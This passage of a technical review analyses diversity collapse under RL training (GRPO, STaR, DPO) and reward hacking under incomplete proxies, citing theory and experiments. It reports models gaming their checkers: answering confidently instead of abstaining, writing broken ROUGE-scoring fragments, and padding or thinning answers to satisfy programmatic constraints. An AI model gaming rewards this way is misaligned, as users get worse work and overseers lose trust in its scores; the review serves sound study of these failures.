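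The claim about the direction is better supported. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that, under this kind of update, a right answer that starts out more probable than any other ends up with all the probability in the limit. A ratio of 55 to 1 is already a severe loss of variety compared with 3 to 1.

GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. At 99% success, this makes a right answer's advantage about 0.1 instead of 0.01. The division changes how fast the policy moves along its average path but not the path itself, so the ratios in the table stay the same. Groups in which every answer is right still contribute nothing, and at 99% success with eight samples per group, these make up 92% of groups.

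Sinha and colleagues also state that their equation holds with any entropy bonus or KL penalty, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But a penalty changes the objective and adds its own term to the equation. At the optimum of an exact KL penalty, the ratio of A to B is again 3 to 1. The equation therefore describes runs without a penalty, or the early part of runs with a weak one.

### When chance does the work

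Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, start from a different equation and find no systematic gain at all. They model training as a replicator flow, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population according to their fitness:

dp_i/dt = p_i a_i

Each output's probability grows or shrinks at a percentage rate equal to its advantage, so the log-ratio of two outputs changes at the rate a_i − a_j, which is zero for tied answers. If GRPO follows this flow, the ratio of A to B stays at 3 to 1 while both gain probability from the wrong answers.

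However, a real algorithm trains on batches of samples, and a batch of eight right answers may contain seven of A and one of B, or four of each. Each batch shifts that ratio slightly at random, and nothing pushes it back. Biologists call the same process neutral drift when it happens to a gene variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers. Each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's genes, so the variant's share changes at random until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays.

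Under pure neutral drift, an answer's chance of taking over equals its starting share. Each step leaves the expected share unchanged, so the expected share at the end still equals the starting share. By then the actual share is either 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability that the answer has taken over. Since A starts with 75% of the right-answer probability and B with 25%, A should take over in about three out of four runs and B in the rest. If the likelier answer gained systematically, A would take over almost every time.

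Larger batches have less random variation, so drift should slow in proportion to batch size. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a policy with 12 possible outputs, eight of them correct. With batches of 16, one output typically took over after about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, none did within 5,000 steps. This fits the theory, because takeover should require roughly 19,000 steps when batches are four times as large.

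Their equation for the noise doesn't include the advantage, so the noise in their model continues even when the policy is always right. In GRPO, a prompt that the policy always gets right produces no updates, so it causes no drift, though updates from harder prompts can still shift the balance among its correct answers.

### Contrasting predictions for STaR and DPO

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar apply the same framework to two other training methods, STaR and DPO. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) samples reasoning from a model, keeps the samples that reach the right answer and fine-tunes the model on them. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of outputs in which one is labeled as better, and raises the probability of that output relative to the other without using a separate reward model.

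For STaR, they predict that the most likely right answer ends up with all the probability. The log-ratio of two right answers a and b grows at the rate (p_a − p_b)/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of right answers. In the four-output example this is 0.20/0.4 = 0.5, about four times the rate in Sinha and colleagues' equation. The STaR rate also doesn't fade as the policy improves, so the collapse here is exponential.

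That prediction depends on how they model STaR. They set a right answer's fitness to its share of the right samples, and the replicator equation then multiplies that fitness by the answer's probability, so frequency counts twice. If the model instead refits exactly to its filtered samples, frequency counts once and the ratio doesn't change, as in the theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues. Ordinary gradient steps on the logits fall in between. Their rate is (p_a − p_b)(1/ρ − 1), or 0.3 in the example, and it falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. Chance would still change the ratio, though, because STaR keeps training on its samples even when all of them are right. Neutral drift may therefore describe late STaR training better than late GRPO training.

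They predict the opposite for DPO, that right answers become equally likely. DPO pushes less on a preferred output the further ahead it already is, so the rarer of two right answers gains on the more common one. But standard DPO measures how far ahead an output is relative to the reference model's probability, so right answers would tend toward equal gains over the reference. They would become equally likely only if they started that way. Even if all right answers were equally likely, an idea that the model can phrase in ten ways would get ten times the probability of an idea it can phrase in only one.

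Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar combine these predictions in their Diversity Decay Theorem. When the objective gives diversity little or no weight, STaR collapses onto one right answer, GRPO drifts until few right answers remain, and DPO evens out probabilities without regard to meaning. They limit the theorem to these three algorithms and add that a very small entropy bonus doesn't prevent any of these outcomes.

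### What divides the two analyses

The analyses disagree about GRPO because they measure the size of a training step differently. Gradient ascent makes the change that raises expected reward most for a given step size. Sinha and colleagues measure size by the change in the logits. Raising a common output's logit moves more probability than raising a rare one's by the same amount, so most of the step goes to common outputs. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar measure size by the change in the probabilities relative to their previous values. This measure gives the natural gradient, which removes the factor p_i, so dz_i/dt is a_i instead of p_i a_i.

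In Sinha and colleagues' analysis, the average update concentrates probability on some equally rewarded answers over others, and sampling noise matters only when two answers start with exactly the same probability. With the natural gradient, the average update doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers, so only sampling noise can shift them.

A language model fits neither description exactly, because it has no separate logit for each whole text. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) give the more general rule in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. Let U_i be the gradient of log π(y_i) with respect to the network's weights. A small update that reinforces text j with advantage A_j and learning rate η changes the log-probability of text i by about η A_j (U_i · U_j), where U_i · U_j measures how strongly the two texts are coupled. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to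 a set of mathematics problems, pairs that used the same method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods. Reinforcing one solution by induction should therefore raise the probability of other solutions by induction, but barely raise or even lower that of a geometric proof.

A long text may have a probability of 10^−50, and the difference between two such probabilities is too small for the systematic gain in the log-ratio equation to have a noticeable effect. The gain can matter only for groups of texts whose probabilities rise and fall together, such as all solutions by one method, or for single choices such as the next word. Sinha and colleagues therefore apply their result to final outcomes.

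Coupling may also explain why "Certainly!" spread as an opening in the two Qwen models that Chang and colleagues trained on BLEU. Neither concentration nor drift explains this well. If training always favored the likelier answer, a rare opening should have become rarer. Under neutral drift, it would have had only a small chance of spreading in one model, let alone both. Perhaps "Certainly!" tended to occur with, or share weights with, something that BLEU did reward, but nobody has tested this.

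### A test with three right answers

In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a softmax policy for 300 steps to choose among 20 outputs, three of them correct. With so few outputs, they could observe the probability of each one. They tried three starting ratios of probability among the correct outputs, with five random seeds for each ratio.

| Starting ratio | Starting share of the first answer | Runs in which it came to dominate |
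|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 33% | 3 of 5 |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 41% | 5 of 5 |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 57% | 5 of 5 |

From an even start, one answer came to dominate in every run, but the winner varied, with the second and third answers winning one run each. Both mechanisms predict this, but they differ on the other two rows. Under pure neutral drift, an answer starting with a 41% share would win all five runs only about 1% of the time, and one starting with a 57% share about 6% of the time. The results clearly favor a systematic gain. That outcome was nearly guaranteed, because the policy had one logit per output and followed the ordinary gradient. The experiment therefore confirms the derivation but does not show which geometry a language model follows. The concentration was also incomplete. After training, the entropy among right answers, a measure of how evenly they share their probability, was 32%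 of its maximum in runs that started with the mild skew and 16% in those that started with the strong one.

Lochab and colleagues add that an answer is hard to recover once it becomes rare. The chance that an answer with probability p appears at least once among K samples is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With eight samples, this is 57% for p = 0.1, 8% for p = 0.01 and under 1% for p = 0.001. An answer that doesn't appear gets no reinforcement, and it loses probability when the answers that do appear are reinforced. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible, which is too strong for a language model, because updates on related texts or other prompts can bring back an answer that the model has stopped producing.

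### Adding the missing preference

If an indifferent objective permits collapse, one remedy is to make it prefer a particular balance. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which they call inverse probability scaling. The policy still samples a common outcome more often, but earns less from it each time, and the two effects cancel. The logits then follow

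dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i R

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. For two tied answers, the log-ratio changes at the rate −(p_i − p_j)R. In the four-output example R is 2, so the log-ratio of A to B now falls at 0.4 where it used to rise at 0.12. The policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, that is an even split among right answers. With graded rewards, an outcome worth half as much as the best still gets half as much probability, so the method gives up some reward as well as breaking ties.

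They tested this on a grid where an agent starts in one corner, moves one cell at a time and collects a reward where it stops. In two dimensions, four separate regions offered the same top reward. GRPO ended up in one of them, even with an entropy bonus, while the scaled version found all four. The scaled version's distance from the reward-proportional target was 0.0030, almost 90% lower than GRPO's 0.028. In four dimensions, with 16 such regions, its distance was only about 29% lower than GRPO's (0.00037 compared with 0.00052).

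The gain is probably smaller because the method estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in the current group of samples. If there are many more possible outcomes than samples, most of the sampled outcomes appear only once. They all get the same estimate, and dividing every reward by the same number changes nothing. The problem is extreme in language because two sampled texts are almost never identical, so somebody has to decide which texts count as the same answer.

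The gains are large where a program can decide that. On puzzles with several valid hypotheses, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid block structures and 10% of the valid logical formulas. With scaling, it recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. Group size still mattered, as the model recovered only 18% of the causal graphs with groups of four.

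In another of their grid experiments, two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. Choosing evenly among the paths would favor the first end point by 5 to 1, but a policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached it almost every time. With scaling, the policy kept using both end points but still settled on a few paths to each, because the correction applies only to what the developer has defined as an outcome.

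Lochab and colleagues add the preference through a penalty. Let s be the success rate, q the policy's distribution among right answers and u the uniform distribution over them. Their method, UCPO, maximizes

log s − τ KL(u ‖ q)

The penalty is zero only when all right answers are equally likely, so for any τ above zero the best policy always answers correctly and gives each right answer the same probability. The gradient weights each right answer by (1 − τ)q + τu, whereas GRPO weights it in proportion to q. With τ = 0.2, the paper's value for language models, the weights of A and B change from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.70 and 0.30.

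A still has the larger weight, so the correction isn't immediate. If gradient ascent follows this objective exactly on the logits, the log-ratio changes at the rate (q_A − q_B)(1 − τ − s). The likelier answer's lead grows until the success rate s passes 1 − τ, which is 80% here, and only then shrinks. An entropy bonus over all outputs also encourages variety, but among wrong answers as well as right ones. In the 20-output test, stronger bonuses kept the right answers balanced but led to more errors.

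Lochab and colleagues defend the even split as the safest choice. If some change in conditions rules out up to k of m right answers, an even policy keeps at least 1 − k/m of its probability on usable ones, and no other policy guarantees as much. This argument depends on all right answers being equally worth keeping. A checker that reads only the final answer accepts any text that ends correctly, and most such texts are nonsense, so a policy that was truly uniform over them would produce unreadable output. UCPO stays far from that extreme because it reweights only texts the model has sampled. But the probabilities of long texts differ by many orders of magnitude, so its formula, as written, gives nearly all of the τ share to the least likely right answer in the group, whether that answer contains a new idea or just an odd phrase.

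Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar try to avoid rewarding odd phrasing. They combine an entropy bonus with a penalty for placing probability on pairs of similar right answers, as judged by a separate similarity measure. Ten paraphrases of one proof then count as little more than one. In their 12-output simulation, a broad range of settings kept all three groups of right answers in use with almost no errors. With a language model, the result would depend on how well the similarity measure distinguishes different ideas.

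### What happens in language models

Lochab and colleagues trained three language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, without a KL penalty on 10,000 competition problems. They report Pass@K averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K sampled answers is right.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
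| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO improved Pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points but lowered the smallest model's Pass@1 by two points. It beat the best rival method by less than one point on every model. The largest gain highlighted in the paper, ten points on the 2024 AIME competition, amounts to three problems out of 30.

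Pass@K is also an indirect measure of variety among right answers. If a model solves a problem with probability P, its Pass@K on that problem is 1 − (1 − P)^K, however it divides P among different solutions. For example, a model that always answers "red" when asked for a color of the rainbow has a perfect Pass@64. A low score shows that the model almost never solves some problems, which is a real loss but separate from a loss of variety. Lochab and colleagues measured variety more directly, by calculating what fraction of the mathematical expressions in a right solution appeared in no other right solution to the same problem. The average was 0.182 with GRPO and 0.215 with UCPO.

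Entropy can also be a misleading measure of variety. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained image generators that add a fixed amount of random noise at each step. The entropy of each step therefore stayed constant, but the finished images grew more alike. This shows why researchers need to measure variety in the finished outputs, although it isn't a case of collapse among equal answers, because the images earned different rewards.

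d'Aliberti and colleagues have the strongest measurement so far, from October 2026. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with many right answers, such as coloring a graph or planning with limited ingredients. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so rewording doesn't count as variety. They then calculate the chance that two right answers to the same problem are different solutions. This is 0 if the model always gives the same solution and 0.5 if it divides its right answers evenly between two, and it doesn't depend directly on the success rate.

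One study compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after training with GRPO and two related algorithms, on five kinds of task and with five random seeds. Variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, that number fell to as few as 22. In a smaller model that had lost almost all its variety, neither 50% more training nor larger groups of samples restored it.

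Seven leading commercial models also gave highly concentrated answers. On the first three levels of difficulty they were right 99% of the time, but two right answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters was right on only 27% of its prompts, but its right answers differed 57% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-coloring problems eight times each without an error, but averaged only 1.16 different colorings per problem. These figures come from finished models, so they can't show how much of the concentration came from reinforcement learning. Turning off explicit reasoning made right answers more varied in some of the models and less varied in GPT-5.6 Sol.

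Their own remedy is to store one example of each solution the model finds and to train on the stored examples equally often. In a store of k solutions, training pushes a solution with probability p in proportion to 1/k − p. The push is strongest for the rarest solutions, and it continues even if the model doesn't find them again. For a model with half a billion parameters, this raised the chance that two right answers differ from 0.004 to 0.376, and the share of problems solved within eight attempts from 44% to 75%. Storing only one solution per problem achieved 58% of the gain in variety, so much of the benefit came from retaining past successes. Five rival remedies, including UCPO, produced at best gains in particular tasks. A KL penalty could preserve as much variety, but on average it lowered accuracy.

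Concentration may eventually harm accuracy too. Huang and colleagues, who also measured coupling between texts, found that models from the Qwen and Phi families improved under GRPO and several variants, then abruptly lost most of those gains. They prove, under assumptions about learning rates and text lengths, that these algorithms concentrate on one strategy per problem, and argue that a model needs many strategies to solve a varied set of problems. As a remedy, they suggest four solution methods to the model for each training problem and penalize it if some methods gain faster than others. With this remedy, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3% for the best existing method. GRPO with the suggestions but without the penalty also scored 43.3%, so the suggestions alone don't explain the gain. The evidence that concentration causes the sudden losses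 is weaker, because a run that becomes unstable for some other reason could lose variety and accuracy together.

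## The case that ignored qualities are traded away

Concentration and drift change which of several equally rewarded outputs a policy produces. An ignored quality can also disappear because the outputs that earn more reward have less of it. Economists have long studied this problem in pay schemes, and AI safety researchers have adopted their argument. On this view, if an ignored quality competes with a rewarded one for effort, length or attention, optimization will shift that resource to the rewarded quality.

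### One budget, two qualities

Suppose a model divides one unit of effort between accuracy, a, and caution, c, so that a + c = 1. The true value of its work to users is √a + √c, so both qualities have diminishing returns. The reward is √a.

| Accuracy | Caution | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.09 |
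| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Starting from an even split, maximizing the reward raises it from 0.71 to 1 but lowers the true value from 1.41 to 1. Each further shift of the budget adds less to the reward and lowers the true value more. The last hundredth of the budget raises the reward by 0.005 and lowers the true value by 0.095. If a model started at a = 0.2, its true value would rise at first, so the reward would appear to work in early tests.

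With the same reward function but no shared budget, accuracy and caution can each reach 1 regardless of the other. Training still raises a to 1. But changing c neither affects the reward nor makes room for more accuracy, so training doesn't push c in either direction. If c stays at 0.5, the true value rises from 1.41 to 1.71.

This loss occurs between level sets. With the shared budget, outputs at a = 0.5 can have any amount of caution up to 0.5, but outputs at a = 1 have none. An exact KL penalty keeps the proportions within each level set the same, but this can't preserve caution if the top level set contains no cautious outputs. The penalty can then protect caution only by limiting the gain in accuracy.

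A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else creates a similar conflict between answering and admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0. If a wrong answer harms the user as much as a right one helps, the guess's true value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that some reported gains from training with such checkers come partly from models answering confidently where they used to abstain. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that one model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

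### Paying for one of several tasks

The classic economic analysis is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others, and the worker decides how much effort to put into each. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

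For the courier firm, speed is easy to measure and care with the parcels isn't. Let B₁ be the value to the firm of a little more effort on speed, B₂ the value of a little more effort on care, and k the amount of care a driver gives up for each extra unit of speed. If the firm measures speed perfectly and drivers put some effort into both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay for speed reduces to

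α = B₁ − k B₂

Suppose a unit of speed and a unit of care are each worth 1 to the firm. If k is 0.5, drivers give up half a unit of care for each unit of speed, and the firm should pay 0.5 for speed. If k is zero, the tasks don't compete and the firm can pay the full value of 1. If k is −0.5, paying for speed also produces more care, and the best rate is 1.5. Economists call tasks substitutes when effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost.

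Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an extreme case in which workers can move effort freely between tasks. In their example, a client can measure a home-repair contractor's punctuality but not attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the best contract of the kind they study pays a fixed sum, because any bonus for punctuality would draw all the effort to punctuality. The result depends on their assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the client wishes.

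*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this argument to AI. In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among dimensions of quality, each with diminishing returns. The agent's behavior reflects the evaluation with weight λ and its designers' real aims with weight 1 − λ. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation leaves out. In the example of accuracy and caution, caution gets 0.2 of the budget when λ = 0.5 and about 0.01 when λ = 0.9.

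Wang and Huang describe this outcome as inevitable under any training method. But their model assumes that every quality takes effort away from the others, so it excludes qualities that take no effort and qualities that improve along with the rewarded ones. They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools. Each pair of tools can work well or badly together, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools, while spending on evaluation usually grows more slowly. The evaluated share of qualities would then shrink toward zero. Their claim that the distortion grows with the unevaluated share doesn't follow from the theorem they cite.

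### Proxies that leave attributes out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how much damage an incomplete proxy can do. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. A resource constraint limits the attributes jointly, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

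Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and so increase the proxy. They add that this needn't be a bad result, since people may care little about the unmentioned attributes.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. An attribute the reward function doesn't mention must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than any given standard. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the latter. If the true value in the earlier example were a + c, it would stay at 1 however the model divided its effort, so ignoring caution would do no harm. With square roots, ignoring caution lowers the true value, but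 by at most 0.41, because caution can't fall below zero.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four equal 5. It then falls to about 14 as the first two reach 7.1 and the others reach zero.

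One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing the unmentioned attributes. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but there may be few gains left. With caution fixed at 0.5 and the budget fully spent, accuracy can't rise at all. Another remedy is to keep revising the proxy so that it rewards whatever people would currently gain most from. A designer who started at a = 0.2 would reward accuracy up to 0.5 and then stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that these revisions bring steady improvement, provided the robot moves slowly compared with the revisions and doesn't waste resources.

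*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and finds conditions under which a proxy can lead to disaster even when it includes every attribute people care about.

### Proxies that only create ties

A designer might hope to avoid this with a proxy that is only less detailed than the true objective. It would treat some outcomes as equal when people prefer one of them, but it would never reverse a preference. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy a simplification if it also keeps every tie in the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it favors one policy over another when the true reward favors the second. A simplification is therefore unhackable, so raising its expected reward can never lower the expected true reward.

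Their example is a robot that cleans a house. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, and the proxy counts clean rooms. For a robot that follows a fixed plan, the proxy is a simplification, because any two rooms are worth more than any one room alone. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, higher than cleaning only the kitchen.

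Randomness also makes the original proxy hackable. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. A second robot cleans only the attic nine times in ten, and both the attic and the bedroom the rest of the time. Its expected proxy reward is 1.1 and its expected true reward is 1.15. The second robot therefore scores higher than the first on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

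The same construction works whenever a proxy gives equal reward to two outcomes but people prefer one of them. Mixing a tiny chance of something with a higher proxy reward into the worse outcome makes it beat the better one on the proxy, while barely changing its true value. If nothing has a higher proxy reward, mixing a tiny chance of something with a lower one into the better outcome also makes the worse outcome score higher. The construction fails only when the proxy is constant, because then no outcome has a higher or lower reward.

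Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for tasks with many steps. Suppose a set of policies includes all small adjustments around some policy, and the true reward is not constant on that set. Then a proxy can be unhackable on the set only if it is constant or ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the set to policies that score nearly as high as possible doesn't avoid this result. Since a language model's policy is a probability distribution, almost any reward that ignores something people value is hackable in this sense.

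The definition is very strict, however, because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful improvement exists anywhere, whether or not training would find it. When the proxy is the number of rooms cleaned, the robot still earns the highest reward by cleaning the whole house, which is also the best outcome for its owner. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

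A shared resource makes the harm much easier to predict. Suppose all three rooms are equally valuable to the owner, but the robot earns a reward only for cleaning the attic. If the battery lasts long enough to clean the whole house, the robot has no reason to avoid the other rooms. If it lasts only long enough to clean either the attic or the other two rooms, the robot cleans the attic, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

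### A bonus for quantity in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment run between 2009 and 2012 with 126 workers at five electronics and clock manufacturers in Fujian province. The managers measured each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of the items and didn't record who had made them. After a baseline period, each worker spent one period with a bonus for output above a target and another with only an encouraging letter. Inspectors secretly checked every item.

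Output was 16% higher with the bonus than with the letter alone, and the average defect rate was 1.6% instead of 1.2%. After adjusting for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues estimated a 72% relative rise in defects. That estimate uses logarithms of defect rates, and about a quarter of the rates were zero, so the plain averages are a better guide to the size of the increase. The factories still gained, because output rose even after subtracting the defects.

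The trade-off appeared clearly only among workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defects by 97%. Workers who already earned a piece rate raised their output by less than 4%, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to their maximum speed.

The letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline, and the adjusted estimate shows no increase in defects. Workers apparently could produce more without taking less care. Earlier studies of such bonuses had mixed results, and many found little or no loss of quality. In many of these studies, employers could observe quality even though they didn't pay for it, which may have protected it.

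### Summaries trained on ROUGE

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) provides an early example from language models. It used three methods to train a model to summarize news articles: imitating human summaries, reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, and a mixture of the two. ROUGE, a relative of BLEU, scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a human-written one. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

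| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE score and the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, broken sentences. One summary, which contains the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races.", scored 50 on ROUGE, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.6.

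*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that the model may have gained ROUGE by losing some of what it had learned by imitation. The table partly supports this. Mixed training improved on imitation in every column, so some of the gain in ROUGE came with no loss in the other columns, but the last 1.3 points came with a loss of almost three points in readability. We can't tell from the results whether the fragments raised the score by adding words from the human summary or appeared because ROUGE barely penalized them. Only the first would be a trade. The models that Chang and colleagues trained on BLEU kept writing readable prose, so rewarding overlapping words doesn't always have this effect.

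### Instructions that a program can check

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in recent language models in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. Developers often train models on requests with added constraints, such as a required number of words. A program checks the constraints, and the reward is the share of them that the answer satisfies, so an answer that ignores the request can still earn the full reward. When asked to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with little more than the digits from 0 to 4. Judges gave this answer 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

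Yoon and colleagues trained three models with up to 8 billion parameters on this reward, two of them both with and without explicit reasoning. On average, the models satisfied the constraints in 45% of test prompts, up from 27%, but another language model's rating of the quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. In the smallest model without explicit reasoning, the average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Constraints on individual words, which had been the hardest for the models to satisfy, produced both the largest gains in satisfied constraints and the largest losses in quality.

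This pattern fits a trade-off, because a short answer has fewer chances to break a rule about words. But quality also fell by 1.3 points on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraints before training. The models seem to have learned to write thin answers even where they may not have needed to.

For the smallest model, a stronger KL penalty protected quality but prevented most of the learning. At β = 0.05, quality stayed at its original level of 3.98, while constraint satisfaction rose by less than one percentage point.

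Another approach is to reward some measure of the missing quality. Yoon and colleagues tried a bonus for answers to which the original model assigns high probability when given the request without the constraints. The trained model exploited the bonus by repeating predictable phrases. Its answers grew to 1,677 tokens on average, and quality fell to 1.9, compared with 2.2 without the bonus.

The final method, CALIF, gives the bonus only within a range. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its answer to the request alone. An answer above the upper limit earns nothing. Across the five set-ups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 27% to 35% with no loss of average quality, so at least part of the improvement did not require a sacrifice. The ordinary reward raised constraint satisfaction another ten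 points but lowered quality by 1.6 points, and nobody knows how much of that loss was necessary. Training may trade away a quality simply because a thin answer is easier to find than a good one that also satisfies the constraints.

### Qualities that compete with nothing

Many features that a reward ignores don't take anything away from the features it rewards. Writing "large" instead of "big" in a solution to a mathematics problem usually leaves a model just as much room for correct reasoning. In this case, k is zero in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, so the trade-off argument gives no reason to expect word choice to change. If it changes anyway, the cause is more likely to be concentration, drift or a link with some rewarded feature through the network's shared weights.

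Other ignored qualities complement the rewarded one. If writing out each step clearly helps a model avoid mistakes, a reward for correct answers will also encourage clear steps. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that both substitution and complementarity already appear in the economic literature. Predicting which ignored qualities are at risk therefore requires some knowledge of whether each one takes effort away from the rewarded quality or supports it.

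Repeated training runs can help identify a trade-off. If a quality competes with the reward, it should fall in nearly every run and fall further as the reward rises, whereas neutral drift should lead to different alternatives in different runs. If the competition is over a limited resource, such as answer length, loosening that limit should also reduce the decline.

How much a feature lowers reward can also depend on the task. Synonyms such as "big" and "large" are interchangeable in most answers, but "large" breaks the rule if a prompt forbids the letter "e".

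## The case that ignored differences hide errors

A scorer that treated "big" and "large" as the same word would miss a broken rule of that kind. On another view, such misses are the main danger of rewards that ignore some differences. If a scorer gives a good output and a bad one the same score, people who rely on the score can't tell them apart. This argument comes from research on image classifiers and applies only partly to rewards.

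### Two kinds of adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the familiar kind, a change that means nothing to a person alters the model's output, as when faint noise makes a classifier label a 3 as an 8. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the opposite failure, in which a change that matters to a person leaves the output the same.

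*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines both kinds for small changes. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an input x, and O(x) the label people would give it. Both definitions start from an input where the two labels agree and change it to x* by a distance of at most ε.

- x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x), on the assumption that such a small change leaves O(x) as it was.
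- x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) but O(x*) ≠ O(x), and people can still recognize x* as belonging to some class.

The classifier is wrong about x* in both cases, and without a limit on distance the same x* can be either kind of error. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a 5 as a "3". The picture is a sensitivity error when compared with a 5 that the classifier gets right, and an invariance error when compared with a real 3.

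*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric example of how an ignored direction can hide an error. Points lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. A classifier predicts which sphere a point is on, but it calculates the distance from the center using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. The other ten account for about 2% of a typical point's squared distance, so the classifier gets nearly every ordinary test point right. Yet an adversary can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only those ten coordinates, and the classifier's output won't change.

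### Different pictures with identical outputs

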